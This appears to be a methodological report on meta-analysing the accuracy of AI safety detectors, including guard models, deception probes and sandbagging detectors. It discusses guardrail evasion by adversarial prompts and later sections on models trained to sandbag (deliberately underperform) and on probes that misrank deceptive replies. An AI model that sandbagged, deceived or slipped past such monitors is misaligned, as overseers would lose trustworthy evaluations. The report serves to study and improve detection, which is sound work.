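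The most recent survey, *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 meta-analyses published in 2024, 24 of them on AI. Sixty-one looked for causes of variation between studies, and 44 of these gave enough detail to identify the statistical model. Of those 44, 28 (64%) used the bivariate model, while 14 (32%) still analysed the two rates separately. Only 20 of the 83 meta-analyses with clear information on thresholds had a common one, and even among the 28 that used the bivariate model for subgroups, only seven did.

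Mischinger and colleagues also found signs of data dredging. Meta-analyses that reported a significant difference between subgroups had examined a median of five features, compared with 1.5 for those that tested for differences and found none significant, although the two groups of meta-analyses included about the same number of studies. The typical subgroup contained six studies. Anyone who borrows from medical practice to evaluate detectors should therefore follow the recommended methods rather than imitate the average published meta-analysis.

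*New measures improved the reporting of heterogeneity* proposes replacing I² with the area of the prediction region and the median odds ratio. The median odds ratio measures how far apart the odds typically are in two randomly chosen studies. It is 4.4 for OLMo's true positive rate, so if we picked two benchmarks at random, the odds that OLMo flags a harmful item would typically be 4.4 times as high on one as on the other. Unlike I², the median odds ratio does not rise just because the benchmarks are larger.

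### Fourteen guards and one false positive rate

Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 guard models by recall, which they argue is the most important measure because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard ranked first. The largest model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed 75% of the unsafe samples. The researchers conclude that some well-known guards are dangerously conservative.

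Guards that flag more tend to rank higher by recall, whether or not they can tell safe from unsafe. The paper doesn't list false positive rates, but readers can calculate them for RealToxicityPrompts, the only dataset with safe samples, from precision, recall and the number of samples. The table shows six of the 14 guards. The last column is the AUROC implied by each guard's recall and false positive rate on RealToxicityPrompts, assuming that safe and unsafe scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

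| Guard | Parameters | Recall, all data | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | False positive rate | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 80% | 46% | 0.75 |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 73% | 31% | 0.78 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 62% | 25% | 0.76 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 38% | 12% | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33% | 22% | 11% | 0.63 |
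| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 20% | 7% | 0.67 |

Qwen Guard catches more than twice as much toxic text as ShieldGemma, but it also flags almost four times as much safe text. Their implied AUROCs are nearly equal, so most of the gap in recall probably comes from their different thresholds. Harsh and colleagues suggest that large guards miss so much because their developers trained them with more conservative thresholds. Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard do flag little safe text, but they also have the lowest implied AUROCs in the table, so conservative thresholds are probably only part of the explanation.

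Qwen Guard's false positive rate of 46% overstates how often it would flag ordinary requests. The study counts a prompt as safe if its automated toxicity score is 0.5 or lower, but many of these prompts are borderline, with about 79% scoring above 0.3. Qwen Guard flags about 25% of the 7,479 prompts that score 0.3 or less (own calculations), which is still far too many for most products.

The study also reports a "ROC-AUC" for each guard, but this figure equals the guard's balanced accuracy. This happens when software calculates the area from yes-or-no labels instead of scores, because the curve then has only one point between its two ends. Qwen Guard's figure is 0.689, well below its implied AUROC of 0.75. Pooling such figures with score-based AUROCs from other papers would penalise guards whose evaluators had recorded only labels.

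Recall by type of harm has a similar limitation. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, has the highest recall of the 14 guards on profanity (92%) and harassment (90%), but it catches only 19% of violent content. It also flags 36% of the safe prompts (own calculation). Safe prompts don't belong to a type of harm, so these results don't show whether EthicalEye is good at recognising profanity or flags most text that resembles it.

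The study provides only one pair of rates per guard for the bivariate model, despite its 79,331 samples. Adding safe examples to the other three datasets would help a later meta-analysis more than adding tens of thousands of toxic prompts.

### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many harmful examples as safe ones, whereas real traffic is mostly safe. Suppose a service uses the invented detector from the first table and receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

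| | Harmful requests flagged | Safe requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% |
| All scores up by 0.5 | 569 | about 33,900 | 1.7% |

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, more than 96% of flagged requests are safe. The shift catches 197 more harmful requests and adds almost 24,000 false alarms, although AUROC is still 0.92.

Improving the true positive rate would help little. If the detector caught all 1,000 harmful requests at the same false positive rate, 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 372 but its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, 27% would be correct (own calculations).

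Whether this matters depends on what happens to flagged requests. A service that only sends them to a second, more expensive classifier can tolerate many false alarms. One that blocks the user or pays people to review each case cannot. Hu expresses the trade-off as an average cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − TPR)

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is the loss from a miss relative to the loss from a false alarm. When 1% of items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest loss of the six general-purpose models, at 0.15 per item, even though it misses more than half of harmful content on average. A filter that flagged nothing would have a loss of 0.10, so under these assumptions the service would be better off without any of the six (own calculation). When half the items are harmful, as in Hu's test sets, Gemma-2-9B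 has the lowest loss and misses only 7.5% of harmful content.

Precision on a benchmark therefore does not predict precision in use. Qwen Guard's precision was 69% in the study by Harsh and colleagues, where 55% of the samples were unsafe. With the same error rates and one harmful request in 1,000, it would be 0.2% (own calculation). Leeflang, Deeks and Rutjes (2012) note that predictive values, which include precision, typically change with how common a disease is. They propose a version of the bivariate model for pooling predictive values, and compare its results with values projected from pooled sensitivity and specificity. For detectors, projecting from pooled sensitivity and specificity seems safer, because a benchmark's makers choose its share of harmful examples. A developer can calculate precision from the pooled error rates and the share of harmful requests in their own traffic.

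Low false positive rates are hard to measure. If a detector flags none of 100 safe examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe examples with no false alarms. Many benchmarks consist mostly of harmful content, so they measure the detection rate more precisely than the false positive rate, which matters more.

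### Which counts to publish

A meta-analyst needs four counts from each benchmark: positives flagged, positives missed, negatives flagged and negatives passed. Many papers leave them out. In the meta-analysis of dental AI, only seven studies reported all four counts or gave enough information to reconstruct them exactly. Precision and recall are enough to recover the counts if the paper also gives the number of examples in each class, as Harsh and colleagues do. F1 or balanced accuracy alone is not enough, because many different pairs of error rates give the same value.

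Along with the counts, papers should explain how the evaluator set the threshold, on which data, and whether they set it before the test. The recalibrated Apollo probe shows why the exact procedure matters. Papers should also state how the evaluator handled unusual outputs, such as errors and Qwen Guard's "controversial" label.

Publishing the score of every example is better still, since readers can then calculate AUROC and the error rates at any threshold. Hu has released each model's decision and confidence for every item. Even counts at several thresholds are useful. Derezea and colleagues describe a statistical model that combines results from studies with different numerical thresholds and estimates both error rates across the whole range. This method would suit a guard model whose scores are on the same scale everywhere, but not probes trained separately for each subject model, because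 the same score may mean different things from different probes.

### Which figure to pool

The choice between AUROC and error rates depends mainly on who sets the threshold. If a guard comes with a fixed threshold, or returns only "safe" or "unsafe", buyers will get whatever error rates it produces on their traffic, and the bivariate model is the right way to estimate those rates. AUROC measures ranking ability, which these buyers can't use because they can't change the threshold.

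The case for AUROC is stronger if the developer can see the scores and choose the threshold. Resetting a threshold to a given false positive rate takes only safe examples, and the developer can get these from ordinary traffic, which is almost entirely safe. In the first table, a developer who reset the threshold on each benchmark would get a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 37% on all three. The shifts would no longer matter, and a pooled false positive rate from the original threshold would be misleading.

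Even then, AUROC is less useful than the true positive rate after the evaluator has reset the threshold on each benchmark's safe examples. Detectors with the same AUROC can catch anywhere from 7% to 66% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Evaluators could publish this rate after resetting next to the true and false positive rates at the original threshold. A large difference between the two sets of results would mean that developers need to recalibrate the detector on their own traffic, while a low true positive rate after resetting would mean that recalibration won't be enough. The benchmarks would need many more safe examples than most now have, because with only 100, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on a single example.

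## Whether published benchmarks represent the cases to come

An evaluator who applies a pooled AUROC or pooled error rate to the next benchmark assumes that it will come from the same population as the earlier ones. Shrinkage also requires this assumption, called exchangeability. If it fails, a prediction interval can be too narrow or centred in the wrong place, even if the evaluator calculated it carefully.

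### What exchangeability requires

Let θ₁ to θₖ be a detector's true scores on k existing benchmarks, and θₖ₊₁ its true score on the next one. The scores are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution is the same in every order:

p(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ₊₁) = p(θ_π(1), θ_π(2), …, θ_π(k+1)) for every reordering π

If the k + 1 benchmarks are exchangeable, someone who saw their scores without names or dates could only guess which score belonged to the new benchmark.

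Exchangeable scores can still differ widely, and the benchmarks don't have to be a random sample. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence stays exchangeable however long it continues, its members behave like independent draws from a single distribution of unknown shape. The random-effects model also assumes that this distribution is normal.

Evaluators can check exchangeability by counting record lows. If it holds, the score after the first ten has a 1 in 11 chance of being the lowest so far, and the next two scores have a 1 in 66 chance of both falling below all ten. If new benchmarks keep producing record lows, the assumption is probably wrong.

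An evaluator who expects one kind of case to be harder can make the weaker assumption that cases are exchangeable only within each kind. For example, prompted lies might be exchangeable with other prompted lies, and trained lies with other trained lies, but not prompted lies with trained ones. This accounts for the differences the evaluator knows about, but not for unrecorded ones.

### The next benchmark and the next deployment

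Exchangeability is most plausible for the next published benchmark, because researchers reuse one another's material. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023.

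There is also a practical argument for it. Anyone who chooses a detector for its past scores assumes that those scores help predict how it will perform on new cases. A random-effects model makes that assumption explicit and produces a forecast that can be proved wrong.

There is much less reason to think that published benchmarks represent the traffic of a deployed classifier. In the same review, 113 of the 144 datasets are exclusively in English. About half consist of prompts written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published the datasets, and very few contain natural conversations between users and models. A prediction interval based on such datasets forecasts performance on another dataset of the same kind. A company whose customers write in Portuguese has little reason to think its traffic comes from the same population as these datasets.

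The mix of published benchmarks changes over time. Of the 25 datasets published between 2018 and 2021, 14 tested for social bias. Röttger and colleagues found 13 datasets published from August 2023 onwards that were designed to elicit unsafe replies from models trained to be safe. A new benchmark is more interesting to publish if existing detectors do badly on it, and developers then have a reason to train on it. We should therefore expect a detector to do worse on benchmarks published after its release than on those published before.

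A further objection is that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm, which is why Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, consider it ill-posed to validate one against another. This is a good argument against pooling everything labelled "safety", but a weaker one against pooling ten benchmarks of prompted lies.

### Training overlap and the ten-guardrail study

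The best-known evidence that guard models do worse on new prompts comes from Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, many of which disguise a harmful aim as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

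The reported gap of 57.2 percentage points is the difference between those last two figures. Overall accuracy is as high as 85.3% because nine-tenths of the prompts were public. If the two groups counted equally, Qwen3Guard's accuracy would be 62.4% (own calculation).

Two guards lost fewer than ten points, and Young suggests that they may be better choices against new attacks. But the comparison is flawed because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will classify most harmless prompts correctly, so its overall accuracy will fall when they make up a smaller share of the set, even if it catches the same proportion of harmful ones.

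Young's published totals are enough to estimate how each guard did on harmful prompts alone. The last three columns are this report's own calculations, which assume that each guard was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

| Guard | Reported drop in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Drop on harmful prompts (points) |
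|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real and slightly larger than reported. LlamaGuard 3 8B's drop almost disappears, because the model misses about four-fifths of harmful prompts, whether public or new.

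The two guards with the smallest reported drops catch more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard. But they classify only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard, so part of their advantage may come from flagging more prompts overall. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B passed only 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe, but for about another 38% it gave no verdict that Young's software could read, and these counted as errors (own calculation). A product that blocked every request without a readable verdict would get very different results from the same guard.

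It is harder to establish why Qwen3Guard did so much worse. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. Young also wrote the new prompts in different styles from the public ones, using styles expected to work against guards. One printed example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably allow. Some public prompts are also hard. The ten guards together were wrong 57% and 55% of the time on two public collections of jailbreaks.

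To isolate the effect of training overlap, researchers could write new prompts by the same recipe as a public benchmark, so that the two sets differ only in whether a developer could have trained on them. They should also test guards whose training data are public and don't include the benchmark. If those guards do equally well on both sets but another guard does worse on the new one, overlap probably explains the difference.

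The simplest precaution in a meta-analysis is to compute the prediction interval only from benchmarks that the detector's developers could not have trained on. A recent publication date does not guarantee this, since more than half of the 2024 datasets reused older material. The evaluator also has to check the prompts against older datasets.

### Which results get published

Readers see only the benchmarks that someone chose to run and report. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents of 29 leading language models. Thirteen contained no safety results, and 11 of the other 16 used undisclosed private data. Only 14 open safety datasets appeared in the documents, six of them just once. These were tests of language models, but developers of detectors have the same freedom to choose.

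Popularity also affects which benchmarks they choose from. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Those with prominent authors or code that ran without changes received more citations, but code quality made no clear difference. The study gives no evidence that popular benchmarks are easier, but developers are more likely to have trained on them, so choosing them can make training overlap worse.

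Leaving out a single bad result can make a large difference. The baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten benchmarks, with a lowest score of 0.374. Without that benchmark, the mean would have been 0.724, and the rough prediction interval would have started at 0.41 instead of 0.30, which would have excluded the omitted score (own calculations).

Medical reviewers look for missing studies by using a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average. If researchers tend not to publish small, disappointing studies, the funnel will be emptier on one side. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by regressing the results on their standard errors.

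The usual version of Egger's test doesn't work for AUROC, because the standard error depends on the AUROC itself. The competition judge's six logit AUROCs have a correlation of 0.99 with their standard errors, even though each result has the same number of rows (own calculation). Egger's test would give a false sign of missing studies here, because the correlation is only a property of the scale.

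A better test for AUROC replaces the standard error with a measure that depends only on the number of examples:

s = √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

The evaluator regresses logit AUROC on s = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe examples in the benchmark. The value of s is 0.20 for a benchmark with 50 examples per class and 0.06 for one with 500, so a positive slope means that smaller benchmarks tend to have higher scores. Reviewers of diagnostic tests use a similar method for odds ratios.

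Even this version is weak evidence for detectors. With fewer than about ten benchmarks, it will usually miss a real problem. Dataset size is also related to content. Röttger and colleagues found that small datasets tend to cover one narrow topic with author-written prompts, while large ones are often broader and generated from templates or by language models. A slope could therefore mean that narrow topics are easier to classify. Developers can address the problem more reliably by listing the benchmarks before running them and then publishing every result.

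### When the labels change

Labelling rules differ between benchmarks, and researchers often leave the labelling to a judge model. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a judge reassess the same outputs with different descriptions of the requested behaviour, and the measured success of attacks changed. If a benchmark uses such verdicts as labels, changing the description can change a guard's score even when the guard and the text stay the same.

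How researchers generate the examples also matters. One attack in the study uses a second language model to help write its prompts. When Hong and colleagues replaced only that second model, the attack's success rate against the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%. Two benchmarks built from this attack could therefore have the same name but different prompts and very different shares of successful attacks.

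Some attacks fail only because the subject model doesn't understand them. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of harmful requests asked directly, but to an average of 24.8% when one of 16 attacks disguised them. If a benchmark labels only successful attacks as positive, a guard's correct flag on a failed attack counts as a false positive. With a stronger subject model, the same flag could count as a true positive.

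Differences in software can have similar effects. Chu and colleagues could run only 39% of the benchmark repositories without changing the code. Some had stopped working after an update to a library they depended on, and research groups may fix such problems differently.

Evaluators can measure the effect of labelling differences by relabelling every benchmark with one written definition and one judge configuration, then pooling the results again. If τ² falls substantially, much of the original variation came from those differences. Relabelling with a second judge would show whether the conclusion depends on the first. Evaluators should also have people check a sample of the labels, since using one judge everywhere makes its mistakes consistent but doesn't remove them.

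### Many results from few sources

A meta-analysis can include many results and still contain little independent evidence. Scores from the same dataset share its label errors and quirks, and scores from one research group share its prompts and software. For example, the judge's six competition results come from two datasets.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on programs that try to detect lies in what people write or say. Seventy-four of them used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could do well by recognising the source of a review instead of the lie. Because all 74 reports share this flaw, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

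A three-level model accounts for this by splitting each score into four parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + bⱼ + wᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the i-th result from source j, and μ is the overall average. The term bⱼ is a difference shared by every result from that source, wᵢⱼ is a real difference between results within it, and eᵢⱼ is sampling error. The model estimates one variance for b and another for w. When sampling error is small and each source supplies the same number of results,

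SE² ≈ σ²_b/m + σ²_w/k

where m is the number of sources and k the total number of results. Adding more results from the same sources reduces only the second term.

The sentiment-analysis study introduced earlier, *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, uses this model. It pools 195 accuracies from 20 studies, which contributed 2 to 39 each. On the meta-analysis's transformed scale, the variance was 0.020 between studies (about 71% of the variation) and 0.008 within them (29%). The formula therefore gives a standard error of 0.032, which agrees with the published confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85.

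Treating all 195 accuracies as independent would have given an interval of 0.78 to 0.82. The 195 results estimate the average only about as precisely as 27 independent results would. The study doesn't give a prediction interval, but its variances imply that the accuracy of a new program in a new study could be from about 0.46 to 0.99 (own calculations).

A developer who will use a detector on a new kind of data needs both the between-dataset and within-dataset variances to forecast its performance. If only the subject model is changing and the dataset is already in the analysis, the developer can start from that dataset's average and needs mainly the within-dataset variance.

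Analyzing detector results often requires a slightly more complicated statistical model, because the results can share a dataset, a subject model or both. If every dataset includes the same three families of subject models, the families don't belong to any one dataset, so the evaluator can include one term for the dataset and another for the family, and estimate a variance for each.

### Robust variance estimation

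Sometimes an evaluator knows that results are related but can't describe how. Robust variance estimation corrects the standard error of the average without a full model of the dependence. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the pooled mean from each result and multiply the difference by the result's weight.
2. Add up these weighted differences within each source, then square each total.
3. Add the squares together and divide by the square of the total weight.

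In symbols,

SE² = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ − μ̂))² / (ΣⱼΣᵢ wᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢⱼ is now the weight of a result. If the results from one source all lie on the same side of the mean, their differences add up before squaring, and the standard error grows.

Suppose four datasets each supply three equally weighted results, with these invented distances from the mean in logits:

| Dataset | Distances from the mean | Total | Square of total |
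|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| B | −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 | −3.0 | 9.00 |
| D | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 22.5. Dividing by 12² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.40. Squaring the 12 distances separately, as if they were independent, would give 0.23.

This basic formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few sources, so analysts usually apply a correction and take the multiplier from a t distribution. With four equal sources, the distribution has three degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 3.18. Most detector evaluations have so few independent datasets that the correction matters a great deal. Robust estimation provides only a confidence interval for the average, so a prediction interval still needs the variances from the three-level model.

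### What the largest precedent adds

Loconte and colleagues meta-analyzed 3,653 programs tested on 97 datasets in 161 reports. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) when half the statements were lies, and I² was 99.6%. Their study is the closest large precedent for a meta-analysis of lie detectors, although it excludes lies told by language models.

They estimated a variance of 0.29 between datasets and 0.55 between reports, on the logit scale. They don't publish a prediction interval, but these figures are enough to calculate one. The mean logit is 1.07 with a standard error of 0.08, so a 95% interval for a new dataset in a new report is roughly 1.07 ± 1.8. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 32% to 95%, and about 12% of new results would be worse than chance (own calculations). With thousands of results, we can estimate the average accuracy to within about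 three percentage points, but we can still hardly predict the accuracy on a new dataset in a new report.

The interval also casts doubt on the paper's main conclusion, that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%. The pooled figure is an average, which can't establish a ceiling by itself, and the fitted model implies that nearly half of new results would be above 75% (own calculation). A ceiling might still exist for well-designed tests, since some of the high scores probably come from flawed data such as the hotel reviews.

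The moderator analysis needs similar caution. Testing a program on a different dataset from the one used to train it lowered predicted accuracy from 81.1% to 76.4%. This supports the concern about training overlap, although the drop is far smaller than Qwen3Guard's. The same analysis predicts an accuracy of 12.8% on datasets whose makers inferred the labels from unreliable evidence. Loconte and colleagues warn against taking this figure at face value, because almost all such datasets came from one kind of online source, so the model could not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source. Adding the moderators also raised the estimated variance between datasets from 0.29 to 2.73, whereas useful moderators would normally lower it.

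Their published formula has terms for the dataset and the report but none for real differences between programs tested on the same dataset in the same report. The sentiment-analysis study includes such a term. Its absence from their formula probably explains why some tiny differences look so certain. For example, one family of programs has an advantage of half a percentage point, which is about nine standard errors from zero.

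Loconte and colleagues did not test for publication bias because, they said, studies of such programs rarely give p-values, but a funnel test based on sample size does not need them. They included unpublished preprints and recorded every program in each report, not only the best one. Meta-analysts of detectors could easily take both precautions.

### Eight benchmarks and three abilities

Benchmarks with different names can also test the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for such overlap in eight safety benchmarks. They evaluated 192 language models rather than detectors, but the method would work for both.

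Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability while allowing for differences between questions. In the version used here, the probability that a model gives the desired answer to a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The remaining value, a, measures how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from those just below it.

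Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then examined how these abilities correlated across the 134 models with complete data. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging both nearly counts one of them twice. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with those two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Five of the eight benchmarks give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, so a model could raise its plain mean by refusing more requests of every kind, just as a guard can raise its recall by flagging more.

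The three abilities may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the judge. The two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scoring model, and the two in the contextual-harm group look for particular strings of text. Eight benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the abilities are summaries and not necessarily validated constructs, and that the data don't clearly show whether there are two abilities or three.

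If eight benchmarks measure only three abilities, they provide less evidence about a fourth than eight benchmarks that each measure a different ability. Treating each ability as one observation would raise the t multiplier in the usual prediction interval from 2.4 to 12.7. This adjustment is crude, but it shows how much the interval depends on what counts as a separate benchmark.

To repeat the analysis for detectors, researchers would need many detectors tested on the same examples. Oblakov and colleagues' comparison of 35 guards on 19 groups of benchmarks has the right structure and would be enough for a rough look at which benchmarks agree. Estimating the difficulty of individual examples would be harder. Even with well over 100 language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed extra statistical constraints to get stable estimates.

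Their method can also make evaluations much shorter. They chose each question according to the model's previous answers and estimated scores on three of the benchmarks from about ten questions each, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions gave. Evaluators could use the resources this saves to build new benchmarks. They can't shorten a new benchmark this way until someone has run many models on the full version to learn which questions are informative.

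### Forecasts that can fail

The direct way to test exchangeability is to publish a prediction interval before a new benchmark appears and check it afterwards. Loconte and colleagues recommend part of this procedure when they suggest that researchers "freeze" a trained model and then test it on newly collected data. For a detector, the full test would have four steps:

1. The developer publishes the detector, or deposits it with an independent evaluator, and makes no further changes.
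2. The developer publishes a 95% prediction interval for a named measure, together with the benchmarks and method behind it.
3. The developer states which future benchmarks will count, for example the first 40 public datasets of prompted lies with at least 100 examples per class.
4. The independent evaluator runs the detector on all of them and publishes every result.

Without the third step, the evaluator could choose convenient benchmarks later. The step also requires the developer to describe the population the interval is supposed to cover.

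Checking the intervals would take many benchmarks. Suppose intervals that should contain 95% of new results contain only 80%. A test at the 5% level would detect this shortfall 59% of the time with 20 independent benchmarks and 92% of the time with 40 (own calculations). Running more detectors on the same benchmarks would help less, because one unusually hard benchmark can make all their forecasts fail together. Several developers would probably have to pool their forecasts to reach 40 benchmarks in a reasonable time.

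Counting successes would also reward very wide intervals. A standard scoring rule avoids this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses, with lower scores being better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the interval. The competition judge's interval of 0.11 to 0.996 would score 0.89 whenever it contained the result. The interval for EleutherAI's text-based detector, 0.65 to 0.99, would score 0.34 if it contained the new AUROC, but 2.34 if the new AUROC was 0.60.

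Competitions with secret test sets are a convenient place to start, because the organisers could require a prediction interval with every entry and score it along with the detector. Researchers could also run a retrospective version now by taking a guard released in, say, 2023, calculating an interval from its scores on benchmarks published before its release, and testing that interval against its scores on benchmarks published since. The guard could not have been trained on the later benchmarks, apart from any older prompts they contain. Many of the later scores are already public, though, so the researchers would have to fix their method and list of benchmarks before looking at those scores.

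## When there are too few independent tests: sandbagging detectors

A three-level model or a public forecast needs results from many sources, and research on sandbagging detectors has only a few. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The best of its judge models detected sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.91. With MALT's 1,505 sandbagging-like runs and 1,014 manually reviewed harmless ones, the standard error of that AUROC would be about 0.006 (own calculation). But every sandbagging run came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had instructed to underperform. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic.

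### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, published in December 2025, describes a harder test. A red team prepared models that might be sandbagging, and a blue team tried to work out which ones were. There was a trial game and then a final game, each with two sandbaggers and three harmless models. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

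The blue team classified one of the five models correctly after the first phase and two after the second. Taylor and colleagues report that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, mostly misled the team. Probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, but because the team ran out of time, the researchers established this for one of them only after the game.

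Harmless models caused false alarms for several reasons:

- The red team had given some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, which set off the probes.
- Changing the prompt sometimes raised a harmless model's test scores as much as a sandbagger's.
- Fine-tuning also improved some harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.
- One harmless model was a small model padded to look larger, and the blue team found its weak performance suspicious.

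Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team, and a rough calculation supports that decision. The blue team gave each model an overall probability of sandbagging. Matching each of the two sandbaggers with each of the three harmless models gives six pairs, and a pair is ranked correctly if the sandbagger got the higher probability. The team ranked two pairs correctly after the first phase and three and a half after the second, counting a tie as half. The AUROC therefore rose from 0.33 to 0.58, but the standard error of the second figure is about 0.29 (own calculations). Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence, because random guessing would produce one time in ten.

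Counting the two games as two benchmarks doesn't help much. The blue team did better in the trial game, where it caught one sandbagger and raised no false alarms, but the red team had made only a token effort. Two results are also too few for the usual prediction interval, which needs at least three.

Later researchers have tested new detectors on the same models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it learned in training. With the add-on, the final game's two sandbaggers described sandbagging-like behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. The result is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't add an independent set of sandbaggers to the evidence. The comparison group also matters, because the ordinary Llama model from which both sandbaggers were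 built falsely admitted to sandbagging on 3 of 11 questions from Cooney and colleagues.

### Five models and one dataset

A transfer test from August 2026 shows how several precise results can amount to a single test. It used three datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the original study of the Apollo probe. For five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the tester trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other two.

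Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on the same sandbagging data, with standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016. In all five models, the role-play probes tended to score sandbagging replies as more honest than honest ones.

Pooling the five results on the logit scale gives an average AUROC of 0.21, with a Hartung–Knapp interval of 0.16 to 0.26. The 95% prediction interval is 0.10 to 0.38 (own calculations, with equal weights). These results support only a narrow prediction. If someone repeated the procedure with a sixth small model on the same sandbagging data, another reversal would be likely.

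These results don't show how well detection would work on a second sandbagging dataset. All five models read the same 932 dialogues, which a larger Llama model had written, so τ here would measure only differences between subject models even with 50 more models.

Even the forecast for the same dataset may be too narrow. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also trained a role-play probe on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on Apollo's sandbagging dataset. Their AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 for that model in the transfer test. They read activations from about halfway through the model instead of about a quarter of the way, and processed them differently. Nobody has isolated which difference matters, but the gap of 0.45 is almost four times the range across the five models.

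### Why a ranking can reverse

The format of the data is one possible cause. The role-play dataset contains free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging dataset contains answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on role-play might learn a stylistic feature that accompanies deception in dialogue but honesty in multiple-choice answers. The near-perfect scores within the sandbagging dataset, even for a model with 1 billion parameters, also suggest that its two classes differ in some superficial way.

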